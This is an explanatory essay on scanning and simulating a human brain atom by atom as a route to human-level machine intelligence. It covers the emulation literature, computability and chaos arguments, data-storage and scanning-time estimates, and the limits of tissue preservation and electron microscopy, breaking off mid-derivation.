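# Scanning and Simulating a Human Brain Atom by Atom as a Route to Human-Level Machine Intelligence

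## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called "mind uploading", is a proposal to build a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Most versions start from a map of the brain's nerve cells and their connections. In the atomic-scale version, a scanner would instead record the type and position of every atom in one human brain, and a computer would then use the laws of physics to calculate how those atoms move, one very short time step at a time. If the scan is accurate and the physics is right, the model ought to do whatever the brain would have done in the same circumstances, including think. It would then be a human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work a capable person can do, and its builders would have needed almost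 no theory of how thinking works.

People have put forward brain emulation in general as the most promising route to human-level artificial intelligence, and this is the starting point of *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on emulation's prospects. The standard technical reference is an earlier report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). It divides the work into three stages: scan the brain, interpret the scan, and simulate the result.

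On the atomic-scale route, the scan produces a list of atoms with their coordinates. Sandberg and Bostrom saw poor prospects for scanning a living brain even at the level of single connections between cells, so in practice the brain would come from someone who had died, and the scan would take it apart. Interpretation turns the scan into a model that a computer can run. Doing this from a map of cells takes a lot of work, because software has to trace each fibre through a long stack of images, find the connections and estimate how strongly each one acts. Interpreting a list of atoms should require less biology, because the software has to work out which atoms share bonds and correct for measurement errors and damage from preservation. Simulation then runs the model with a simulated body and perhaps some surroundings, since a brain normally works with a steady flow of signals in and out.

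### The parts of the brain, from large to small

An adult human brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms and contains an estimated 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), about 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, has about 16 billion, and the rest of the brain has fewer than one billion.

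A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along a fibre called the axon. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, and at most synapses the first neuron does this by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Estimates for the whole brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. The best count, 164 trillion give or take 17 per cent, covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Experience changes the number and strength of synapses, and most neuroscientists regard these changes, called plasticity, as the physical basis of learning and memory. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

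The next level of detail below the synapse is molecular. Ion channels are proteins that form pores in the neuron's outer membrane. They open and close to let charged atoms through, which produces the neuron's electrical signals. The types and numbers of channels vary between parts of a neuron. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains that this makes every neuron's behaviour unique in principle. Other proteins detect neurotransmitters, release them, or strengthen and weaken synapses. A single protein has thousands of atoms.

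In a two-part article for the magazine Cryonics (1994), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the number of molecules in a human brain. He took a brain of 1,400 grams, four fifths of it water, and divided the mass of each kind of material by the weight of a typical molecule. This gave about 1.2 × 10^21 protein molecules, 2 × 10^23 lipids (the fatty molecules of cell membranes) and 4 × 10^25 water molecules. At three atoms per molecule, the water contains about 1.2 × 10^26 atoms, which is most of the atoms in the brain. The whole brain therefore has roughly 10^26 atoms, or about a million billion for every neuron.

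### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another by imitating the other machine's basic operations. As Sandberg and Bostrom use the terms, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of cause and effect that produces them, at some chosen level of description.

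They give a formal version as well. Suppose the original system has a state x(t), receives inputs I and produces outputs O, according to two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G, where G turns states into outputs. It simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs match within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f once each state of the model is paired with a state of the original. Under this added condition, a clever choice of G alone cannot produce the match.

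Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's wings and feathers.

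Taken strictly, the formal definition is too demanding for a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that two copies with minutely different starting states will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the errors of the model stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated person need not say the same word at the same moment as the original, only something the original might well have said. No atom-by-atom model could do without that allowance, because tiny errors in the positions of jostling atoms grow very quickly. (The third stage keeps the name "simulate" all the same; there the word just means running the model.)

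### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one by John Fiala, to classify how much of the brain the model might have to represent. The level of emulation is the smallest kind of part that the model includes.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
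| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
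| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of molecules, or a mechanical model of all of them |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 onwards, each level adds to the contents of the one before. The scale has no separate level for atoms. The atomic-scale route belongs at level 10 if the model treats atoms as small bodies that push and pull on one another according to ordinary mechanics, and at level 11 if it has to include the quantum behaviour of the particles inside them.

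Models further down the table require less understanding of the mind but more data and computing. A level 1 model would take a deep understanding of the mind and comparatively little computing. At level 10, the data are simple, just types and positions, and physicists know the basic mechanics well, but the amounts of data and calculation are enormous.

The participants in the 2007 workshop that led to the report did not expect emulation to go that far down. In an informal poll, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, which they thought required a scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that parts from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that later emulations would run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum that could capture an individual, and that level 6 or deeper was more likely to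 be needed because of the roles of ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and chance events at synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom mention nobody who thought level 10 or 11 was necessary.

The group was small, roughly a dozen people besides the hosts, and had no experiment that could settle the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues write that experts still disagree on whether a faithful emulation can stop at the level of neurons or must include individual molecules and their shapes, and that only a back-and-forth between models and experiments will decide it. Much depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller parts individually.

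### From Bernal to the Oxford roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which synthetic parts replace brain cells one by one without interrupting consciousness. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to the scan-and-copy version in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought of a person as a pattern that persists while its material comes and goes, and he thought the obstacles to sending that pattern by telegraph were technical. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores the minds of its inhabitants and manufactures new bodies for them.

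The roboticist Hans Moravec gave general readers a technical description in *Mind Children* (1988), in which software takes over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron. Moravec held that what makes someone the same person is the pattern and process in the head and body; "the rest is mere jelly". Merkle made the first careful engineering analysis in a 1989 technical report on using electron microscopes and image-analysis software to map the brain's cells and their connections. He predicted that a full analysis of the cell connections in something as large as a human brain was only a few decades away. In a 1995 sketch, Eugene Leitl considered a wider range of instruments. He proposed freezing the brain, cutting it into blocks less than a millimetre across and scanning them. One option was to use an atomic force microscope, which feels out a surface with a very fine tip, and wear the sample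 away during the scan.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, according to the biography published with Luke Muehlhauser's interview of him. Koene and Merkle attended the Future of Humanity Institute's workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. It brought together specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology and, by design, did not cover the philosophy of mind or the social consequences. The following year Sandberg and Bostrom published their report, which they subtitled "A Roadmap" but described as a first draft.

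Koene has since disputed the subtitle, saying in the interview with Muehlhauser that those involved largely agree the report was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure. It did not explain how to work out what an unfamiliar piece of brain does from the signals that go in and come out. That is a serious gap for a model built from cells. An atom-by-atom model would in principle avoid it, since the behaviour of each piece would follow from the physics.

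### Who has described the atomic version

Several people have described a brain copied atom by atom or molecule by molecule, usually while arguing about something else. The clearest case is Merkle's article in Cryonics, which starts from the premise that the most anyone could usefully know about a frozen brain is the coordinates of each atom in it, and estimates how many bits that record would fill. Merkle wanted to show that future technology could repair the brains of people frozen after death, and deliberately chose a wasteful method because if even that method would work, repair is possible whatever method people eventually use. Merkle thought this much detail unnecessary, and remarked that describing a mitochondrion, one of the cell's power units, molecule by molecule would be excessive when its location and perhaps its size would do.

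Merkle also quotes the IBM physicist Don Eigler, who with Erhard Schweizer had used a microscope tip to arrange individual xenon atoms on a nickel surface. Eigler speculated that someone might one day store enough information about his physical make-up to "reassemble me, atom by atom", which would mean rebuilding his body rather than simulating it on a computer.

Sandberg and Bostrom discuss the computer version as a limiting case. They write that a full quantum simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough, even if theories that tie the mind to quantum physics turn out to be correct. They add that this is probably far more detail than necessary, because thought and behaviour seem to depend on larger structures.

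Critics of uploading have also said it would require molecular detail, but to show how far off it is. The physicist Richard Jones argues in *Your mind will not be uploaded* that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule, so a true simulation of a brain would have to work at the molecular scale, which no foreseeable advance in computing would make possible. *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), a post on the blog Pharyngula, objects that copying a brain would require freezing it in an instant and capturing the position and state of every molecule.

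Defenders of emulation mostly reject that requirement. *Reply to Jones on Ems* accepts that scans will need a good deal of chemical detail as well as fine spatial resolution, but points out that engineers have already emulated some of the brain's input and output systems while ignoring molecules. Koene told Muehlhauser that mapping every molecule in a whole brain would probably be unnecessary, though researchers would have to study molecules closely in representative samples of tissue. He also argued that if emulation required atomic precision, nobody could write a Mac emulator for a PC.

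## Why would copying every atom give a machine human intelligence?

If a model correctly reproduces the behaviour of a brain's parts, it should also have the person's abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom give an example at the level of cells. Suppose brains bind separate features into one concept through coherent oscillations, rhythms in which many neurons fire in step. If the rhythms arise from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if the programmers never knew the rhythms mattered. The atomic-scale route applies the same reasoning to atoms, so a correct model of the atoms will also produce the behaviour of the neurons.

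The builders of an atom-by-atom brain simulation might learn very little from it, even if it succeeded. A 2009 post in the journal The New Atlantis compares such a project to a perfectly accurate simulation of a falling apple, which would not necessarily have led Newton to the laws of mechanics. The builders would still need to know enough about brains to tell whether the simulated one was working.

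### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and nothing non-physical affects what it does.
2. Physicists know the laws that govern its atoms well enough.
3. A computer can calculate what those laws imply, as accurately as the purpose demands.
4. Someone can record the starting state of a brain accurately enough.
5. Someone can build a large enough computer.

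The machine could therefore do the intellectual work that the scanned person could do. If the builders scan a capable person, the result would be human-level machine intelligence.

A commenter on the New Atlantis post, writing as a physicist, made a much shorter argument that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a sufficiently powerful digital computer can simulate it. This version leaves out the scan and assumes that such a computer is available. The post's author replied that even the shorter argument was an open question, because quantum mechanics may be indeterministic and computable functions may not capture the whole physical world.

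The philosopher David Chalmers sets out a related "emulation argument" in *The Singularity* (2010). Its premises are that the human brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. Defeaters are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead.

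Chalmers's argument defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws, and he notes that every other organ of the body appears to be one. He supports the claim about capacity by arguing that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is enough to emulate any machine. Although he describes brain emulation elsewhere in the paper as neuron by neuron, this reasoning is the same as that behind the atomic-scale route. It shows that some possible computer could run the simulation, but it does not show that people will have such a computer, or a suitable scanner, within centuries. For that, Chalmers relies on the general progress of science and technology, which he thinks has no evident limit here. This is a lot to expect from general progress, since the scanner would have to record about 10^26 atoms and the computer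 would have to simulate their motion.

### A proof of possibility and a plan

People use the argument either to show that human-level machine intelligence is possible at all or to propose a way of building it. The second use requires much stronger premises.

| Premise | To prove possibility | To serve as a plan |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is physical | Required | Required |
| Physicists know the laws | Not required, if the laws exist and are computable | Required, in a form that programmers can use |
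| A computer can calculate the laws | Required in principle | Required at an affordable cost |
| Someone can record the starting state | Not required, if a suitable state exists | Required, for a real brain |
| Someone can build the computer | Required in principle | Required, at a useful speed |

Human-level machine intelligence is possible if there is some program that would make a computer do what a person does. A list of numbers that describes a working brain exists in the mathematical sense, whether or not anyone can measure it. The program's speed does not matter if, as Chalmers assumes, speed and intelligence are separate. A simulation that took a million years to answer a question would then be as intelligent as the person it copied, though it would be worthless as a plan for building machine intelligence.

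Most practical doubts about the atomic-scale route, over whether anyone could make the scan or afford the computing, therefore do not affect the proof of possibility. But the proof gives no reason to think that copying atoms is a good way to build an intelligent machine, or that it will succeed before other methods. Chalmers also observes that emulation does not obviously lead beyond the human level, since past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one.

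There are other arguments that human-level machine intelligence is possible, including one Chalmers bases on evolution. He argues that since an unintelligent process with no foresight produced human-level intelligence, people, who can plan, should in principle be able to produce it too, and much faster. Opponents can reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. The emulation argument avoids this objection because it starts from a finished brain.

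### Is the brain physical, and are its laws known?

Chalmers thinks the most important resistance to his argument comes from Cartesian dualism, the view that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. If that were true, a simulation of the atoms would go wrong wherever the mind intervened. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. Even a non-physical influence, he adds, might follow rules that a machine could copy. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

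The atomic-scale route looks strongest on the premise about known laws. Sandberg and Bostrom list "component tractability" among the assumptions of any emulation: scientists must understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them accurately. Gaining that understanding for a model built from cells is a large research programme. In 2008 they counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and the number was still rising. They thought a successful emulation would very likely have to include some of these chemicals, and some ion channels, that nobody had yet discovered. An atomic model would include them automatically, since their atoms would be scanned with all the others and would obey the same well-understood mechanics.

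### Can a computer follow the physics?

The premise that a computer can calculate the laws rests on the physical Church-Turing thesis. A Turing machine, described by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run the rules of any other Turing machine, and so can an ordinary computer with enough memory.

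The original Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a human clerk can calculate by following definite instructions with pencil and paper. The evidence for this is strong because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, mathematicians have defined calculation in many different ways, and every definition has turned out to cover exactly the same functions. But the thesis covers only rote calculation, not the behaviour of brain tissue. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy extended the result to machines, proving that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies four axioms. The axioms describe devices that work in discrete steps and without chance, but physics normally describes a brain as changing continuously and involving chance.

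What emulation needs is a claim about physical systems in general. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, separate three versions of it:

- The modest version is about computing systems only: any function that a physical computer can compute, a Turing machine can compute.
- The bold version holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.
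- The super-bold version adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

The bold version would support the argument. The super-bold version is stronger than necessary. It would require an algorithm that could determine whether a simulated person, living for ever, would at some point take up the violin, and there may be no such algorithm. To run the simulation, a computer only has to calculate the next state from the present one.

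Copeland and Shagrir report that the known laws of physics are mostly computable in the sense required. In a well-known exception, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into a result that is not computable. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that this starting condition is too complicated to be likely to arise naturally, and that physicists never get beyond a few decimal digits of accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of the three versions is true.

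An emulation could succeed even if the bold version were false. The bold version covers every finite physical system at any accuracy, while the argument requires only that a computer simulate one kind of system, warm wet tissue, for a limited time and to a limited accuracy. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose denies that even this is possible, because he holds that human thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism. If Penrose were right, people might still achieve human-level machine intelligence by building an artificial system that used the same processes, but not by simulating a scanned brain on an ordinary computer.

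Simulating a brain atom by atom does not require the brain to be a computer. The post in The New Atlantis holds that all research on emulation starts from the premise that the mind is a computer. The commenter objected that a computer can simulate a jet engine even though the engine is not any kind of computer, and for the atomic-scale route the commenter is right. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the Church–Turing thesis does not support the theory that inner computations explain our mental capacities. Someone who simulates atoms does not have to decide whether that theory is true, because the program calculates what the atoms do and contains no account of thinking.

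Knowing that a function is computable also doesn't tell us how much time or memory it takes to compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, whether a computer can approximate a process closely enough depends on how the process behaves, the numerical methods used, and the time and memory available. This has to be worked out case by case.

### Chaos

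In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Copeland and Shagrir take an example from Pitowsky, in which a particle bounces between mirrors inside a square and every round doubles the error in its position. Predicting the position to within half the width of the square after k rounds requires knowing the starting position to within 2^−(k+1) of the width, which for a hundred rounds is about one part in 2.5 × 10^30. Each further round requires measuring one more binary digit of the starting position, and no instrument can keep doing this indefinitely.

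The same would hold for a chaotic brain, where small differences can also affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a decision about a sensation. So an emulation would soon make some choices that the original would not have.

However, a simulation does not need to match the brain's exact future, if it even has one. Heat constantly jostles the brain's molecules, and its synapses are unreliable. If the jostling had gone slightly differently this morning, the person would have had a slightly different day but the same memories, skills and habits. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is that a model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise.

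The post in The New Atlantis warns that errors at the lowest level may cancel out like noise or may add up to wild differences in behaviour, as happens when a computer's processor malfunctions at a small but regular rate. Which happens depends on the kind of error. Random errors in the positions of atoms resemble the jostling that a brain already tolerates. An error in the formula for a force, however, pushes the same way every time. If it made one type of ion channel open slightly too easily, it would do so all over the brain at every moment, and the simulated person might have a seizure. Such an error could be tiny for each atom and still fail the noise standard. No one has shown that the force formulas available for atomic simulation would meet that standard for a whole brain.

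The same standard makes the scan somewhat less demanding. A preserved brain has stopped working, so a scan would miss anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, such as a telephone number the person was repeating. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to cause amnesia for the time just before the scan. They think memory and character survive in the brain's lasting structure, and cite as evidence people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, some of whom had no brain activity for a while.

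### Analog signals and randomness

Sandberg and Bostrom call it "surprisingly common" for people to doubt that a digital computer could simulate the brain because voltages and concentrations vary smoothly, while a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. Their answer is that the computer can use more digits. If it stores a signal as a number of M bits, the ratio of the signal to the rounding error, in decibels, is about

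20 log₁₀(2^M), or roughly 6 × M

Every extra bit halves the rounding error. Recordings of the electrical field in brain tissue commonly vary by millivolts, with background noise of tens of microvolts. The signal is at most about a hundred times larger than the noise (40 decibels), so 7 bits are enough to make the rounding error as small as the noise. With 16 bits, the rounding error would be several hundred times smaller than the noise. Further bits describe differences that the brain cannot rely on.

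Those figures are for voltages. For atoms, the relevant noise is thermal, about 4.2 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model can ignore energy differences smaller than this, except in parts of the system that are isolated from their surroundings or that change too fast for heat to spread through them.

A stronger form of the objection is that continuous quantities might let the brain compute things that no Turing machine can. This is possible in theory, because the digits of a single real number can encode the answers to infinitely many questions, including ones that no program can answer, and anyone who could read the digits in order would have those answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would require preparing or measuring a quantity with unlimited precision, and that there is no evidence that anyone or anything can do so.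 The brain is unlikely to have such precision because it is noisy.

Randomness is a better objection in principle. If we recorded a 1 for every second in which an atom in a radioactive sample decayed and a 0 for every second in which none did, and never stopped, we would produce an infinite string of digits. There are so many more such strings than programs that the chance of any program producing this one is zero. Copeland and Shagrir accept that the bold thesis is false if the universe contains true randomness and allows unlimited memory.

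An emulation would need chance events of the same statistical kind as those in the original brain, but not the same sequence of them. These events may well matter, because some synapses involve so few molecules that a single random encounter can decide whether a chain of chemical reactions begins. Sandberg and Bostrom propose using a random-number program with a long enough period before it repeats or, for anyone who distrusts that, a physical generator attached to the computer and driven by quantum events. Either would fail only if the brain's noise contained a hidden pattern that affects thinking, and they know of no evidence for one. They informally rate it "very unlikely" that emulation would need either analog computing or true randomness.

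### Is a simulated mind a real one?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules for handling the symbols. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

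One response to Searle was to suppose that the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a real Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts his answer, in which the man operates a huge system of water pipes and valves arranged like the speaker's neurons, and the program specifies which valves to open. Searle thought it obvious that there would still be no understanding of Chinese, and that a simulation of brain activity is not the real thing. He would presumably have thought the same of a simulation of atoms, since it would still be a simulation, only more detailed.

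Many philosophers reject Searle's claim that a simulated brain would not understand anything. Chalmers holds that a system which duplicates a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also duplicate the important inner aspects of mind. But the argument for human-level machine intelligence doesn't depend on who is right. In Searle's own examples, the water pipes and the man with the rule book both give the right answers in Chinese, even though he argues that neither produces understanding. For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, because a machine that produces highly intelligent outputs will change the world whether or not it is conscious.

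A simulated brain can do real intellectual work because the product of such work is information. If a simulated mathematician finds a proof, other people can read and check it, and it is as good as any other proof. This differs from simulating a storm, which leaves the ground dry because the simulation produces no actual rain.

The same separation applies to whether the emulation would be the person who was scanned. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, warns that a working emulation might not be conscious, since consciousness could depend on the material as well as the organisation, and that even a conscious one might not be the same person. Kent, a physicist, mentions the possibility that human identity, like an unknown quantum state, is impossible to copy. For somebody who hopes to survive by this method, these are the most important questions, but they do not affect whether the machine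 could do the person's job. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success includes an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally human occupation, and they say that reaching this level does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions.

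## Could every atom in a brain be recorded?

Carrying out the atomic-scale route would require recording the starting state of a real brain. The amount of data is fairly easy to estimate. In Cryonics, Merkle allowed about 100 bits per atom, nearly all of them for its position, at 33 bits for each of three coordinates. Thirty-three bits can distinguish about 8.6 billion points along a line. Across a brain 15 centimetres wide, those points are less than 0.02 nanometres apart, much less than the length of most chemical bonds in living tissue, which is 0.1 to 0.15 nanometres. Merkle also cites a code by Dancoff and Quastler that needs only 24.5 bits per atom.

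Describing molecules takes less space than describing each atom. Copies of the same protein usually fold in the same way, so Merkle could describe a whole protein with about 150 bits: 20 for its type, 99 for its position and 30 for the direction it faces. Giving each position relative to a neighbouring molecule reduces this to 80 bits, and he thought further compression could bring it to 50 or fewer. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed more, 31 bytes (248 bits) per molecule: 2 bytes for its type, 14 for its position, 14 for its velocity and 1 for its state.

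| What the record lists | Number of items | Bits per item | Total in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every atom, at Merkle's 100 bits | 10^26 | 100 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Every atom, in Dancoff and Quastler's code | 10^26 | 24.5 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Every molecule, at Merkle's 50 bits | 4 × 10^25 | 50 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Every molecule, as Sandberg and Bostrom counted | 10^25 | 248 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Every molecule except water | 2 × 10^23 | 50 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

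The two totals for every molecule nearly match, partly by luck, because Sandberg and Bostrom used five times as many bits per molecule but a quarter as many molecules. The total based on Merkle's numbers is 2 × 10^27 bits. His own total, which corresponds to the last row, was only 10^25 bits because he treated water in bulk instead of recording each water molecule.

All the world's disks, tapes and memory chips together hold very roughly 10^22 bytes. A record of every molecule would take tens of thousands of times as much, and even a record without the water would take about a hundred times as much. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2008 that if memory kept getting ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, a million dollars would buy enough for their version in 2069. Storing this much data would not violate the laws of physics. Merkle found that a record of every atom would fit in a little over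 a cubic metre if each bit needed 10 atoms. With the physicist Richard Feynman's more cautious allowance of 125 atoms per bit, it would take about 15 cubic metres.

A scan could probably leave out most of the water safely. Molecules in liquid water constantly change places, and people who simulate single proteins already surround them with computer-generated water. But some water molecules sit in fixed places inside proteins and help them work, so a scan would have to include those.

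### How long would it take?

Reading the atoms is much harder than storing them. Suppose we divide a brain of 1.2 litres into cubes 0.2 nanometres on a side. There are about 1.5 × 10^26 cubes, or three for every two atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a light microscope that shaves a block of tissue with a diamond knife and records up to 200 million pixels a second as it cuts. If a single instrument could examine our cubes at that rate, the scan would take

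1.5 × 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^8 per second) = 7.5 × 10^17 seconds, or about 24 billion years

This is nearly twice the age of the universe. Finishing in three years would take eight billion instruments, about one for every person alive. The example also understates the difficulty. The real microscope's pixels are about 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, more than a thousand times the width of one of the cubes. And 0.2 nanometres is too coarse to separate atoms that share a bond, while halving the width of the cubes would multiply the time by eight.

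Many machines in parallel can make a slow method practical if the job is small enough. For a scan at the level of synapses, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined a thousand electron microscopes with a thousand beams each, which together would record 10^12 points a second and finish in under four years. The same machines would need almost five million years to record the atomic cubes.

### Keeping the atoms in place

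At body temperature, a water molecule moves its own width in a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The atoms have to stop moving before anyone can record their positions, and every known way of stopping them also changes the tissue.

One way to preserve a brain is chemical fixation. A technician pumps in an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins together. For electron microscopy, the usual next steps are to stain the membranes with heavy metals and replace the water with plastic resin. The cells' outlines survive well enough for people to trace neurons and synapses. But this is a bad start for an atomic record, because the removed water contained most of the brain's atoms, and the aldehyde has added atoms and bonds that the living brain never had. *A generalizable and targeted molecular biopsy approach* (Glynn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that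 fixation also squeezes the tissue, eliminating much of the space between the cells. That space takes up about a fifth of a living brain's volume.

The alternative is vitrification, which means cooling the tissue so fast that its water sets as a glass before ice crystals can form. It adds less foreign material and keeps the space between cells open, but it only works on small pieces. Freezing under high pressure can vitrify tissue up to 200 micrometres thick, according to the review *Islet ultrastructure* (2026). A human brain is about 750 times thicker than that. Cooling time grows with the square of thickness, so the centre of a whole brain would take more than 500,000 times as long to cool as the centre of a 200-micrometre slice.

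Even thin slices of brain need protection from ice. Glynn and colleagues tested 18 ways of preparing slices of mouse brain between 100 and 200 micrometres thick. The most reliable was to soak the slices for at least 15 minutes in a mixture of antifreeze chemicals, with at least 10 per cent of a small molecule such as sucrose and some of a larger one such as dextran. Using only large molecules distorted the membranes or let some ice form. The successful mixture still replaced water in the tissue with sugar.

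Whole brains need far more antifreeze. Merkle reported in 1994 that the cryonics organisation Alcor was using glycerol at more than 6 moles per litre, which should keep over 60 per cent of the original liquid from turning to ice. A dose high enough to prevent all freezing injury would itself have caused harm. Ice that forms outside the cells leaves the remaining liquid saltier, which draws water out of the cells.

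Some laboratories combine the methods by fixing a brain with aldehyde and then vitrifying it, which gives time for a high dose of antifreeze to soak in. In 2018 this approach won a Brain Preservation Foundation prize for a whole pig brain, but the judges were looking for intact synapses, not atoms in their original places. People who preserve brains in the hope of later revival mostly use the same test. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, questioned 22 of them. Of the 21 who answered, 17 said that traceable connections between neurons, in enough samples, would convince them that most long-term memories had survived. Nine would accept maps of the molecules, and four would not accept any indirect evidence. The researchers acknowledge that people in this field are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

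### Electron microscopes and the need for many copies

An electron microscope sends a beam of electrons through a thin specimen and forms an image from how its atoms deflect them. In cryo-electron microscopy, the specimen is frozen and needs no stain. Cryo-electron tomography combines images of the same spot at different tilts into a three-dimensional picture.

Electron microscopes have lenses good enough to see atoms, and by 2004 one had reached a resolution of 0.1 nanometres on a crystal. But electrons damage biological material by breaking bonds and knocking atoms loose, so microscopists use weak beams, which produce very noisy images. For single proteins, they can reduce the noise by imaging many copies of the same protein in a purified sample and using software to align and average the images. Each copy has to survive only a small dose. Averaging N copies improves the ratio of signal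 to random noise by the square root of N, so 10,000 copies make the picture a hundred times clearer. In 2020 two groups used this method to resolve individual atoms, at about 0.12 nanometres, in apoferritin, the empty shell of the iron-storing protein ferritin.

A person's brain has many copies of each protein, but only one copy of the whole arrangement. Averaging across the copies of a protein removes the information that differs from place to place, such as which proteins are next to each other and where. It also blurs any parts of the protein that vary in shape between copies.

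In tomography of frozen cells, microscopists commonly limit the total exposure to about 100 electrons per square ångström (an ångström is 0.1 nanometres). In a slice of brain 150 nanometres thick, a column with sides of 0.2 nanometres contains about 500 atoms. About 400 electrons pass through it over the whole series of images, and many of those are not deflected at all. That is less than one electron per atom, which is too few for any software to work out where each atom is from one such series.

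Finer detail also demands a larger dose. Suppose a feature of width d disturbs the beam in proportion to its thickness, which is also about d. If D is the number of particles per unit area, then about Dd² of them hit the feature, and the random variation in that count is its square root. Relative to the noise, the signal is proportional to

d × √(Dd²) = d²√D

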